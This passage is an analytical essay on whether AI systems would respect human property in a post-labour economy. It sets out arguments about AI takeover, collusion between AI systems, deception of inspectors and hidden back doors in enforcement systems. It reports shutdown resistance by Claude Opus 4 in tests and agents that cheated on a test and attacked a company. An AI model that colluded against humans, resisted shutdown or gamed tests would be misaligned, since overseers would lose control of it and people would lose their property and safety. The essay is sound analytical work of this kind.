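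Changing fashions are a weaker threat than continuing progress. A system that goes out of fashion may come back into fashion, and a very capable system could presumably learn to make either kind of bracelet.

If AI progress had a predictable end, the hierarchy could stop protecting humans long before that end arrived. Suppose there are four successive generations of AI systems, A to D, and everyone knows that D will be the last and best. Nobody will make the D systems obsolete, so they can safely rob the C systems once those stop being useful. The C systems know that this will happen however they behave, so they gain nothing by sparing obsolete B systems. The B systems, expecting to lose their savings, gain nothing by sparing A systems, and the A systems gain nothing by sparing humans. The same reasoning applies to a series of trades with a known last round. It fails if no generation can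 be sure that it is the last, so humans would be safer if AI systems remained uncertain about how far progress could go.

### When the best systems have nothing to fear

Filan then asks what would restrain a top tier that knew it would never become obsolete. In his version, the smartest possible AI systems make up 60% of the workforce, less capable ones make up the other 40%, and humans do no work. The top tier is strong enough to kill everyone else.

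Assadi answers that the top tier would still depend on the work of less capable systems, which would fear for themselves. If the top tier robbed humans, those systems might conclude that they would be next and go on strike or demand higher wages. The top tier could survive this, but its labour would cost more, and the extra cost might exceed what it had taken.

Wages could rise even without an organised strike. Suppose a lower-tier system saves half its pay. After the seizure, it thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody will take its savings before it can use them. Its pay is now worth about 5% less to it, so it wants about 5% more for the same work.

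Neither Filan nor Assadi calculates whether that would be enough to protect humans. The following example uses Filan's 60/40 split, but its other numbers are invented. Suppose the AI systems' work produces 100 a year, of which the top tier receives 60 and the lower tier 40. All the property in the economy is worth 400, and humans own 10% of it, or 40. The top tier would keep everything it took from humans, and would bear the whole cost of any rise in the lower tier's wages.

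A 5% rise would cost the top tier 2 a year. The present value of an endless yearly cost is the yearly amount divided by the discount rate, which is the rate at which money loses value the longer one waits for it. At a discount rate of 5%, the cost is 2 / 0.05 = 40. The top tier would break even, because it would gain 40 in property and lose 40 in wages.

Small changes to the assumptions can tip the balance either way:

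| Assumption | Gain from seizure | Cost in higher wages |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 40 |
| The lower tier demands 10% more | 40 | 80 |
| The lower tier earns only 10 a year | 40 | 10 |
| Humans own only 1% of property | 4 | 40 |
| Wages return to normal after ten years | 40 | about 15 |

The discount rate has a limited effect on the top tier's comparison. Property worth 40 brings in about 2 a year at a rate of 5%, so the top tier is comparing 2 a year in extra income with 2 a year in extra wages. A higher rate would reduce the present value of both.

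Humans are safer in this example if they own a small share of the economy, because there is less to take and taking it would alarm the lower tier just as much. If the economy has grown enormously, a 1% share could still make humans rich.

Systems that will be obsolete in ten years have a lot to fear from a rule against useless owners, but they have only ten years of work to withhold. Systems that will always be useful could withhold their work forever, but would have less reason to because the rule would never apply to them. The threat of a strike is strongest if individual systems become obsolete but the lower tier as a whole does not. Each new generation of workers would then know how the top tier had treated retired owners, and would ask for higher pay if it had treated them badly.

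Even then, the lower tier might not get higher wages. An organised strike is hard to sustain, because each system does better if it keeps earning while the others stop. A system that asks for more on its own needs an alternative to the job in case the employer refuses. A human worker can enjoy her free time or grow vegetables, but an AI system with an electricity bill and no use for leisure may have to accept the old wage. It might respond to the danger by saving less, which would reduce investment without making its labour more expensive.

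The example also treats the top tier as one owner. If it consisted of 100 equal firms and one of them took all the human property, that firm would gain 40 and pay only 0.4 more in wages. The other 99 would together pay 39.6 more and gain nothing, so they would have good reason to stop it. Assadi's suggestion that AI systems might police one another is plausible in that case, but less so if the firms can agree to divide what they take.

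### Replacing the lower tier with copies

Filan points out that the top tier might not need to put up with a strike, because it could kill the less capable systems and run copies of itself on their computers. He thinks conquest would be more tempting for AI systems than for humans, since Americans who conquered Alaska could not fill it with copies of themselves.

Even the possibility of being replaced by copies of the top tier would limit what the lower tier could demand. Suppose these copies could do the lower tier's work for 41 a year, and the lower tier now earns 40. A demand for more than 41 would fail, so a strike could cost the top tier at most 1 a year. That loss has a present value of 20, half the value of the humans' property.

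Assadi replies that the spoils would be easier to destroy than land. If the weaker systems ran in a data centre and had warning of an attack, they could blow up the data centre, leaving nothing to steal. Filan expects owners to protect computers better as the computers become more valuable. Assadi thinks the history of computing suggests otherwise. Early computers filled locked rooms, whereas he has dropped his own computer many times. He thinks that as computers have become cheaper, people have put less effort, on average, into protecting each one. Filan answers that Assadi's computer is relatively unimportant.

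Filan and Assadi also disagree about whether AI systems could carry out the threat. Filan doubts that Claude could destroy itself, and thinks doing so is harder for an AI system than for a human. Assadi asks him to imagine millions of Claudes with jobs and bank accounts, all strongly motivated to develop the ability as a bargaining tool. They leave the question open. The answer would depend largely on who controlled the buildings that house the computers. Systems that rent their computing from the top tier may have no way to damage it, and the top tier could remove them by cutting off their access.

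The threat also protects the weaker systems more directly than it protects humans. A system might destroy its own computers if it were about to lose everything, but it would be much less likely to do so if somebody took a human's land. The threat helps humans by making the weaker systems harder to replace, which makes a demand for higher wages harder to ignore.

Assadi has another reason to think the lower tier would survive. Models with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, tend to be more capable but cost more to run. Filan notes that the biggest model can still be the best choice for many jobs because it finishes sooner. But he concedes that tiny models suit some jobs, since nobody would want to build a gigantic brain for something simple and repetitive. If the best possible economy always includes small models, Assadi argues, the top tier would gain little by killing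 the existing ones, since it would have to replace them.

This is a good argument that there will always be small models, but it doesn't show that they will own anything. The top tier could replace a striking workforce with small systems that have no savings and no goals beyond the current task. Such systems would not qualify for property rights even under Assadi's proposal. The cheapest systems might therefore keep their place in the economy permanently but never have anything to lose, in which case their labour would not protect humans.

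### AI models in 2026

Present AI models own nothing and don't bargain for themselves. Companies set their prices and collect the revenue. The market does resemble Assadi's scenario in one respect, because companies sell models of different abilities side by side. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI released four versions of GPT-5.4 in March 2026:

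| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 149.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 146.5 |

The small versions cost less to run, so customers use them for work that doesn't need the best model. This supports Assadi's view that less capable systems can keep a place beside better ones. But it doesn't protect any particular model from being replaced. GPT-5.4 nano scored slightly above Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 144.3 and had been Anthropic's largest flagship seven months earlier. The difference is within the margin of error, but the scores suggest that a small new model can roughly match a large one less than a year old.

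The best models don't keep their lead for long either. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models led it between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Some were overtaken by margins too small to be statistically meaningful, so the real turnover was somewhat slower. Customers also go on using models that are no longer the best, so losing the lead doesn't make a model obsolete. Still, if future systems were overtaken this quickly, they would have good reason to think about obsolescence, and less time than the bookkeeper to build up savings worth protecting.

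AI developers already have to decide what to do with models that are no longer worth the cost of running. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a guide for software developers, the company regularly retires older models, after which requests to them fail. It does this because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Under Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company will keep the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but it doesn't promise to act on them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised these steps as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories.

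Anthropic did more for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it released in March 2024 and retired in January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying customers can still use the model. In its retirement interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for weekly essays. The company chose Opus 3 partly because users loved it and researchers found it interesting, and does not commit to doing the same for other models.

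Retired models are the closest thing today to obsolete AI systems, and Anthropic treats them better than it has to. It does so out of concern for users, research, safety and possibly the models themselves, not because newer models threatened to stop work on their behalf. Storing weights is also far cheaper than supporting a human, because a company can leave a model on a disk for fifty years and then run it again, while a human needs food every day.

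Some models do behave as if they want to avoid replacement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced shutdown, especially if its successor would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but Anthropic reports that it turned to "concerning misaligned behaviors" when the scenario left no other option. This is some evidence that AI systems might fear obsolescence, although the tests involved shutdown, not loss of property. The tests also suggest that a system with this fear might respond differently from Assadi's A systems. It could try to stop the development of its successors and take no interest in retired owners.

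The fear may also be easy to train away. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay written on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, reports that newer Claude models are much less averse to their own retirement than older ones. Anima Labs objects strongly to how companies retire models, and Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. Anthropic has a safety reason to want the change, since models that view replacement more positively would be less likely to resist shutdown, and it says that training them to do so is part of the solution. If such models later held property, they would also have less reason to object when stronger systems took property from humans.

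## The case that AI systems would agree among themselves and take human property

A weak AI system has a selfish reason to defend human owners only if it thinks their loss would make its own property less safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that it would think so. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes two ways humans could lose everything. One AI system might take control of the world, leaving no other systems to alarm. Or several systems might share control and respect each other's property but not that of humans. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which is more likely.

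### A single dominant system

Yudkowsky and Soares count any number of copies as one system if they work towards the same end and don't seriously compete with each other. Another page of the supplement, *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, explains why the story in their book has only one superhuman AI. Their best guess is that AI development contains a threshold like the one that separates humans from chimpanzees, whose brains are quite similar to ours but who have had far less effect on the world.

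They compare this threshold to the one in a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.98 new neutrons on average, the reaction dies out, but if each produces 1.02, it explodes. A reaction that starts with a thousand neutrons will have, on average, less than one left after 500 generations in the first case and about 20 million in the second. A small lead in ability could therefore matter a great deal if it took one system over the threshold before the others.

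Their examples from AI are less dramatic. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and ChatGPT had almost no rivals when they came out. But competitors caught up with ChatGPT, and it did nothing to stop them.

How much a lead matters depends on what the leader can do with it. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether one AI system or several will end up with power, suggests, as a first approximation, comparing how fast the first power-seeking system gains power with how soon the second appears. Suppose the second appears seven weeks later, about as long as the typical recent model has led Epoch AI's index. If the first system doubles its resources every week, it will have 128 times its original resources by then. If it doubles them every year, it will have only 10% more, and it will probably have to take its rival into account.

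Assadi considers a single dominant system unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares think the number of systems makes little difference, because a group could carry out the same plan against humanity as a single system could.

### A rule that protects only AI systems

Two AI systems could agree not to touch each other's things without negotiating a trade. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for this agreement to treat most of the Earth's resources as human property if humans could do little to resist. Human property rules never protected the dodo, and until fairly recently they often did not protect people of other cultures either.

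Assadi expects other AI systems to lose trust in a system that robs humans. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that you would not think a farmer was a thief because he took eggs from a hen in his barn. They argue that an AI system could likewise take human property and remain completely reliable in its dealings with other AI systems. They think all the systems would much prefer taking the property to a "joint hallucination" in which slow, stupid primates control nearly everything.

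The farmer's neighbours are not alarmed when he takes the hens' eggs, because hens have never owned eggs under any rule that the neighbours depend on. In Assadi's scenario, humans have owned property for decades under the same law as AI systems. Taking that property would be more like a farmer announcing that the family next door no longer owns its land. The other neighbours would want to know the reason and whether it applied to them. An AI system might be reassured if humans lost their property for being human, but not if they lost it for no longer working, since that reason could later apply to the AI system too.

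A rule against human owners would also be harder to apply than a rule about eggs. Suppose a human-owned company owes wages to a thousand AI systems and leases land to a thousand more. If AI systems abolished human ownership, they would have to decide who takes over the company's debts, land and leases. They would have to decide this only once, so the trouble might be worthwhile if the property were valuable enough. But the AI systems with claims on the company could lose money under a rule that was supposed to protect them.

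Yudkowsky and Soares also ask the reader to imagine a city governed by mice, which make decisions by running over a board with options written on it. By law, the mice own most of the property, and the human residents must use it for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the real power. They can't say when this would happen or what the new government would look like, but they think the original arrangement is too far from the actual balance of power to last.

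Some owners today are nearly as helpless as mice, such as a baby who inherits a fortune or a homeowner in a coma. Other people protect these owners partly out of care and partly because anyone might fall into a coma or leave a fortune to a baby. But nobody in the mouse city will ever become a mouse. The example therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares only if AI systems can't imagine being in the humans' position, and Assadi's three tiers of AI systems are meant to show that they can.

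The mice also own most of their city, whereas Assadi expects humans to own only a small part of the economy by the time they are helpless. Seizing that small part would be less profitable, but humans would be no better able to prevent it.

### Why rational parties fail to agree

AI systems that wanted to rob humans would have to trust each other enough to act together and divide the proceeds without fighting. Assadi doubts they could, based on bargaining theory, which political scientists have used to explain wars.

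The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight. War harms both sides, so they would do better to agree on the likely result without fighting. Suppose two AI systems both want some data centres worth 100. The first has a 60% chance of winning a fight, which would use up resources worth 10 on each side. Fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the first system and 40 − 10 = 30 to the second. Any deal that gives the first system between 50 and 70 is better for both.

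Fearon finds two main reasons why they might still fight. One is that a side may have private information and a reason to lie about it. Suppose the second system has a secret weapon that raises its own chance of winning to 70%, so it now wants at least 60. The first system doesn't know about the weapon and will offer no more than 50. The second can't prove that the weapon exists without revealing how it works. Claiming to have one won't help, because a system without a weapon would make the same claim.

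The other reason is that a party may be unable to commit to a promise. Suppose there are no secrets, but the first system is growing and will have a 90% chance of winning next year. It will then be able to demand at least 80, leaving the second system with 20 or less. It can promise not to do this, but nothing will force it to keep the promise. The second system can expect 30 if it fights now, so it will attack while it still has a reasonable chance of winning, unless the income it would earn in the meantime makes waiting worthwhile.

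Fearon considers a third possibility, that some prizes, such as the throne of Spain, can't be divided. He finds this less convincing because the parties can usually compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) later argued that these cases are really commitment problems. If two princes toss a coin for the throne, for example, the loser may go to war anyway.

These obstacles would make it harder for AI systems to organise a seizure, but they don't give humans much bargaining power. Suppose humans own property worth 40, AI systems have a 99% chance of winning a war for it, and the war would cost them 2. Fighting is worth 39.6 − 2 = 37.6 to the AI systems, so they would not accept a settlement that left humans with more than 2.4. Even if a settlement prevented the war, humans would lose at least 94% of their property. They could keep more only if the seizure had other consequences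 that AI systems wanted to avoid, such as the loss of trust that Assadi predicts.

### How AI systems might learn to trust each other

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have ways of coordinating that humans can't use, such as inspecting each other's minds. The second system in the example could check the first system's mind for a plan to break the agreement instead of relying on its word. If inspection were reliable, it would solve much of the problem of private information.

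Assadi objects that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and are more like brains than like formally verifiable software. He isn't sure that exchanging weights would give AI systems any advantage over humans, whose brains scientists can also scan. This seems to overrate brain scans, which give only a crude picture of a mind, whereas anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model and observe what it does. Assadi agreed on AXRP that researchers can already study the insides of AI systems better than those of human brains.

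But handing over its weights could reveal secrets that a system needs to protect. A dishonest system might also hand over one set of weights and run another, or learn to hide its plans from an inspector. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems might avoid these problems by redesigning themselves to be easy for other AI systems to read. This would take a lot of work, but a guarantee that nobody will cheat could make many new deals possible.

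An AI system could also simulate its partner. Assadi thinks this would clearly be useful. If he were starting a business with someone, he would love to simulate that person a thousand times to see whether they commit fraud. A thousand honest results would be very reassuring, if the simulated partner didn't realise it was in a simulation. Filan thinks AI systems would be much cheaper to simulate than humans, but Assadi doubts that the extra cost would be enough to exclude humans from the property system.

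Simulation could even let systems cooperate without contact, which is known as acausal coordination. Filan gives the example of two parties in different galaxies, each able to do something the other would value. If each can work out that the other will help only if it helps too, both may help. Assadi accepts this when the parties know a lot about each other, but thinks it makes no sense to bargain with a being you know nothing about, because you can imagine another being that wants the opposite.

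To prevent broken promises, two systems could build a third, which Assadi calls a treaty bot, to enforce their agreement. In the example, the growing system could put its weapons under the treaty bot's control so that it could not use them next year to demand a larger share. But one side might hide a back door in the treaty bot while helping to build it, and a less sophisticated party might not be able to check for one.

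Yudkowsky and Soares think that if an AI system offered to build a trustworthy third system together with humans, humans could not tell an honest design from a swindle. But many AI systems could not tell either. If only the most sophisticated systems could check the third system, the agreement would leave out weaker AI systems along with humans, and the weaker systems would still have the same reason to worry about a rule that lets the strong rob the weak.

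The most extreme method is for AI systems to merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to an online mailing list, compared two AI systems to two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each has information the other lacks. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers and employees serve the owners' interests. Dai suggested that merging could be much more attractive for AI systems, which could create a new system to act for both. They could agree on its design, build it where both can watch, gradually transfer their resources to it and then shut themselves down.

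*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, an online post, describes merging as combining two systems' utility functions. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much a system wants it. Suppose one system wants paperclips and the other wants to discover prime numbers. The merged system might try to maximise

0.6 × log(paperclips) + 0.4 × log(primes)

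If the output of paperclips and of primes is proportional to what the system spends on each, the system will spend 60% of its resources on paperclips and 40% on primes. Humans will get nothing, because neither of the original systems cared about them. The post quotes Hanson's comparison with choosing a country for retirement, but merged robots would not need the law that Hanson hoped would protect humans.

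Yudkowsky and Soares allow an exception if one of the systems already cares about humans. If the formula also gave human welfare a weight of 0.01, the merged system would spend about 1% of its resources on humans, which could be a fortune.

Merging doesn't remove the need to bargain, because the two systems still have to agree on the 0.6 and 0.4 weights. Each would have an incentive to overstate its strength to get a larger weight. A system that lets humans switch it off or change its goals would also be risky to merge with, since those humans might then control the merged system too. The systems most obedient to humans could therefore be left out of mergers.

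Assadi sees little point in merging and suspects that people talk about it because it sounds cool. He notes that engineers can already average the weights of two models, but says he knows of no commercial product that uses the technique. But averaging weights is different from building a new system that serves the goals of both models, so the technique's apparent lack of commercial use is weak evidence about whether Dai's idea would work.

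Copies of the same model may cooperate more easily than systems with different designs and goals. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The inquiry found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a single internal model, and none of the agents owned property, so the incident does not show how distinct tiers of property owners would behave.

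Even perfect inspection would not remove the fear that Assadi's argument depends on. An A system could confirm that no B or C system planned to rob it, but it couldn't inspect the systems that will make it obsolete if they don't exist yet. To protect its savings, it would need to bind those future systems, perhaps with a treaty bot that stayed stronger than any newcomer. If AI systems could build such a safeguard, they could protect their own retirement without protecting humans. Otherwise, they would have more reason to keep the existing property rules intact.

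### Ants, pigs and the ice cream seller

People who expect AI systems to rob humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks most people are wrong about why. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or the outsides of skyscrapers. Judging by how fast a colony of meat ants can strip a carcass, she thinks a million ants could carry away the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria every day. They would eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar. Grace guesses that they might want $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

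Grace argues that people don't hire ants because they can't communicate with them. People can't tell an ant what needs cleaning or that they will pay it, and an ant may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. AI systems can communicate with humans, so they would not face this obstacle. They also would not need to explain all of their most advanced ideas. If people could tell ants even "go over there and we won't kill you", both sides would benefit.

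Grace admits that ants can do many things that humans can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything that humans can. She thinks humans could still be useful then by getting out of the way. But this would protect owners very little. AI systems would pay people to leave their land only if this were cheaper than removing them, and people who accepted would survive but still lose the land.

Filan also doubts that a shared language would be enough for humans and AI systems to trade. Ants have no concept of trade, and advanced AI systems might have economic institutions that humans can't understand any better than ants understand companies. Explaining a useful task to a human might then be more trouble than it's worth.

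Assadi replies with his example of Amazon and the ice cream seller. The seller doesn't understand Amazon's legal structure or software, and might not even after ten years of lessons, but Amazon still doesn't take his ice cream. Assadi concludes that each party can take part in the economy at the level it understands, as long as both started out under the same system of property. Humans who understood only houses and shares could keep them, while AI systems used more complicated arrangements among themselves.

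The ice cream seller has advantages that humans in a post-labour economy might lack. If Amazon tried to rob him, he could go to the police, who are far stronger than Amazon's security guards and do not work for the company. In a post-labour economy, AI systems would presumably do the policing too. The ice cream seller also works for a living, while those humans would not. The example shows that a large gap in sophistication doesn't have to lead to theft, but it doesn't show who would protect humans once they produced nothing.

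Filan answers that pigs understand at least the rule against killing, since they don't want anyone to kill them, but humans don't apply even that rule to pigs. Assadi replies that animals break the rule themselves. He says feral hogs, cattle and horses sometimes kill people, and he thinks chickens would too if they were as big as dinosaurs. Filan points out that farmed chickens don't kill people, and people still eat them.

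Assadi also thinks that humans have an unusually strong reason to kill pigs, because almost nothing else in the universe is as good to eat. A paperclip maximiser has no special need for human bodies. Most of the matter that humans control is outside their bodies, so an AI system would give up very little by leaving the bodies alone. This is a reason for AI systems not to kill humans for their atoms, but it makes human land and buildings more tempting by comparison.

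Some participants in online forums argue that humans take land from wild animals because the land is worth more than the animals' labour, and because the animals can't resist and have no powerful allies. They say humans in a post-labour economy would be in the same situation. Others reply that a frail pensioner can't resist a robber either, but she is safe because the police will help her, as the law includes her but not animals.

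That reply raises the question of why the law includes her. One answer from the same debate is that working people expect to grow old and want to keep their property when they do. Another is that pensioners have relatives who care about them. The first reason could also apply to AI systems that expect to become obsolete, but the second would apply to humans only if some AI systems cared about them.

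Laws have also denied some groups property rights for long periods without making everyone else's property unsafe. Under the English doctrine of coverture, a married woman's property came largely under her husband's control. Men could support this rule without worrying that it would one day apply to them. A rule against pensioners would have frightened them much more, because they could expect to grow old. In the same way, AI systems may feel safe under a rule against humans if they see humans as a different kind of being, but less safe if they see them as owners who no longer have productive work.

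### Leaps in coordination ability

Filan suspects that AI systems will discover forms of coordination as far beyond language as language is beyond animal signals. Humans were the first species on Earth to build a technological civilisation, so they are probably not much more capable than that requires. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they had already found every important way to coordinate. Filan can't say what the next one would be, and argues that he deserves some leeway because humans may not be able to understand it.

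Assadi accepts that this is a reasonable worry, but doubts that a leap would have to shut humans out. AI systems might get steadily better at communicating without crossing a line that separates them from everyone else. If they did cross one, some AI systems would probably be left behind but remain useful for other work. Those systems might then fear being treated the same way as humans.

The number of leaps still to come also matters. Suppose AI systems learn super-communication, which humans can't learn. They have a reason not to make it a condition of owning property if they expect a later generation to discover something better, which Filan calls ultra-communication, but not if they know that no further leap is possible. Filan thinks having exactly one leap left is about as unlikely as having none. Eventually, though, there will be no more leaps, and humans would then depend on the weaker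 systems' threat to strike.

It also matters whether the same AI systems can make each leap by upgrading themselves, because if they can, a leap could leave humans behind without leaving any AI system behind. Assadi thinks humans might keep up by upgrading too, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it is unrealistic to expect enhanced humans to compete with superintelligent AI. They would rather hold back AI development and work on making humans smarter first.

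## The case that humans would lose their property lawfully and gradually

AI systems might end up with most of what humans own without conspiring or breaking any law. People who expect this often point to Europe's landowning aristocrats. When the Industrial Revolution began, they lived on rent, owned most of the capital and controlled the political system. Canals, railways and factories needed huge investments, and aristocrats had money to invest. Yet within a century or two they had become a minor force in the industrial countries. In some countries they lost their estates to revolutions or land reforms, but in others they lost their dominance even though they kept their titles and land.

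### Why rentiers fall behind

One explanation is that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Land had been the main source of wealth, but factories earned more and could expand much faster, so an industrialist who started with a small loan could overtake a duke. In a post-labour economy, the best investments might be AI systems, computing power or something nobody has invented yet, and today's property owners may be slow to invest in them.

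A cautious owner could try to buy a little of everything through index funds, but these hold shares of listed companies, and in an economic revolution much of the growth comes from new firms that outsiders can't easily invest in. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, report that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They expect small investors to keep missing some of the best opportunities.

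Owners also find it hard to charge the full value of an asset when they don't understand its new uses. Suppose a field yields a surplus of 10 after the farmer has fed his family. The landlord knows this and charges a rent of 10. A factory on the same field might make 100, but a landlord who knows nothing about factories, and has to compete with other landlords, may charge only 12. The industrialist keeps the rest and reinvests it. Humans who rented land or lent money to AI systems would probably know even less about how much those systems could pay.

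Finally, owners depend on whoever manages their property. Shareholders who own a small part of many companies don't watch any of them closely, and human shareholders might not be able to follow what an AI manager was doing. If the manager took 2% of their assets each year in fees, after 30 years the shareholders would have about 45% less than they would have had without the fees.

These explanations assume that AI systems can save. Industrialists could save because they kept their profits. But if AI systems are cheap to copy, competition may push their wages down to the cost of running them, as Barnett expects in the long run. They would then have nothing to invest, and the owners of land and capital would keep the gains. AI systems could still save during an early period of high wages, or if the law limited the number of new systems.

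The comparison also fails if AI systems have the same goals as their human owners. An aristocracy that owned 90% of the land and also had 90% of the industrialists working loyally for it would not have declined much.

### When a smaller share becomes a real loss

Some writers accept that humans will lose their dominance but don't think this has to hurt anyone. Most of the wealth of the Industrial Revolution was newly created, not taken from aristocrats, many of whom invested in industry and did well from it. A moderately rich person today has better medicine and easier travel than any eighteenth-century duke. Some of these writers add that sophisticated AI systems may deserve a share of the future, just as human children do.

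How well the aristocrats did is disputed. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles, and few of their descendants can live on rents today. Rich descendants of British dukes are easy to find, but England had only 168 peers in 1707.

A bigger difficulty is that those who defend a peaceful decline exclude cases in which AI systems steal from humans or make the Earth uninhabitable. Humans could also become poor without any theft, because the things they need become too expensive. In an example with invented numbers, humans start with 90 units of wealth that grow by 5% a year, and AI systems start with 10 units that grow by 30% a year.

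| | Start | After 30 years | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wealth | 90 | 389 | 4.3 times |
| AI systems' wealth | 10 | 26,200 | 2,620 times |
| Total wealth | 100 | 26,589 | 266 times |
| Human share | 90% | 1.5% | |

Humans are more than four times richer, and they can buy far more of anything that AI systems have learned to make cheaply. But nobody can make much new land. If land prices rise in line with total wealth, land costs 266 times as much as before. Someone whose savings would once have bought 100 hectares can now buy only 1.6, which may not be enough to grow her food.

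The human share falls entirely because of the gap in growth rates. If human wealth also grew by 30% a year, humans would still own 90% of everything. The gap could result from poor investments or from spending. If humans earned 30% a year and spent five-sixths of it, their wealth would grow by only 5% a year, and they could slow the fall in their share by spending less.

The conclusion that a smaller share would make humans poor depends on the assumption about land prices. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive around 5% of world income, far less than in the distant past, and think this share may stay low for a long time. But if the share stays constant, rents still rise as fast as income, as they do in Barnett's production function. If income rose 266-fold, the share would have to fall below 0.1% for land to remain as affordable to humans as it was at the start.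 This could happen if AI systems needed very little land or did most of their building in space. Trammell and Patel expect the opposite in the very long run, when solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

People who already own land would gain from the higher prices. A plot would be worth about 266 times as much after 30 years, so human wealth could grow as slowly as 5% a year only if humans owned almost no land. The danger is therefore greatest for people who rent their homes, own nothing or sell too early. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their homes, but little of a typical home's value comes from the land. The price of the median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

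Landowners could protect themselves by never selling, but this might be hard, because AI buyers could offer sums that seemed enormous at the time and might be very persuasive. Trammell and Patel point out that a person who spent the family fortune would almost certainly never recover it, and neither would her heirs. They expect more families to put wealth into trusts that keep heirs from spending it quickly, and suggest that governments might even need to limit how much people can spend.

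### Taxes that humans can't pay

A country that applies the same laws to everyone can still pass laws that ruin Hanson's retiree. Taxes are one example, since a landowner has to pay them even if she never sells her land.

In one online debate, a critic of the idea that property law will protect humans imagined 8 billion humans living among 8 trillion AI systems that do all the work. If the AI systems voted together, they could outvote humans a thousand to one and tax land or other property so heavily that humans died out.

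In the meals example, the land and energy that keep a human alive would rent for 10 designs an hour, while the human could earn at most 4. Suppose AI voters introduced a tax equal to that rent. An AI system that used the land productively could pay it, but a human without other income could not. She couldn't sell the land either, because a tax that takes all the rent reduces its price to zero. AI landowners would pay the same tax, but AI voters could spend the revenue on themselves.

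Another participant replied, much as Assadi would, that others could then do the same to the AI systems that had voted for the tax, and added that humans leave even the Amish in peace. On this view, secure property suits everyone if nobody knows who will hold power later, as long as owners dislike risk or gain a lot from investment and trade. The critic asked how much they would have to dislike risk and how large the gains would have to be, but nobody gave figures.

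The critic also said that young people let today's pensioners keep their property partly because they expect to retire themselves, partly because they care about their parents, and partly because it would be hard to organise against the power the old have accumulated. The critic thought that only the last of these reasons might also restrain AI systems. Systems much smarter than humans would soon overcome that difficulty.

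Assadi would disagree about retirement, since his bookkeeping system also expects to live on its savings one day. The critic didn't explain why AI systems wouldn't expect the same.

A tax could alarm AI systems that own property less than outright seizure would. An AI bookkeeper that owns shares in a power company, for example, might lose very little to a tax on land. AI systems could keep their retirement savings in shares and vote to tax land heavily, which would ruin humans whose wealth was mostly in land. Humans could respond by buying shares too and using the dividends to pay rent. A tax on all property would reach those shares, but AI systems would also have to pay it.

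Taxes on consumption would be easier to aim at humans. In the debate about AI and inequality, some economists have suggested taxing consumption or health-care spending to support the poor. AI systems don't get ill, and they can reinvest most of what they earn. Even if they owned most of the wealth, these taxes would fall mainly on humans. AI voters could raise the taxes without worrying much about their own retirement.

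### Institutions that no longer need people

Humans could also lose their protection without AI systems ever getting the vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and shop, and partly because these institutions can't function without people. It suggests that the second reason may matter more than people realise, because nobody has seen what happens when it disappears.

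Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and workers receive about 60% of national income. Companies therefore make things that people want, and people can buy those things mainly because they earn wages. If AI systems take over the work, people lose those wages, and companies have more reason to serve whoever still has money, which might include AI systems.

Governments also depend on people. They tax workers, so they gain from keeping them educated and productive. They rely on human soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on their neighbours, and on human officials and judges, who can use their own judgement. A government that collected its taxes from AI companies and used AI systems to keep order would lose less by ignoring its citizens, and would have less reason to defend a human landowner against a company that wanted her land.

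Kulveit and colleagues see a partial precedent in states funded mainly by oil revenue, which often depend less on their citizens and respond less to what they want. Norway is an encouraging exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, police and army.

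Trying to solve one part of the problem could make another part worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would be able to eat, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

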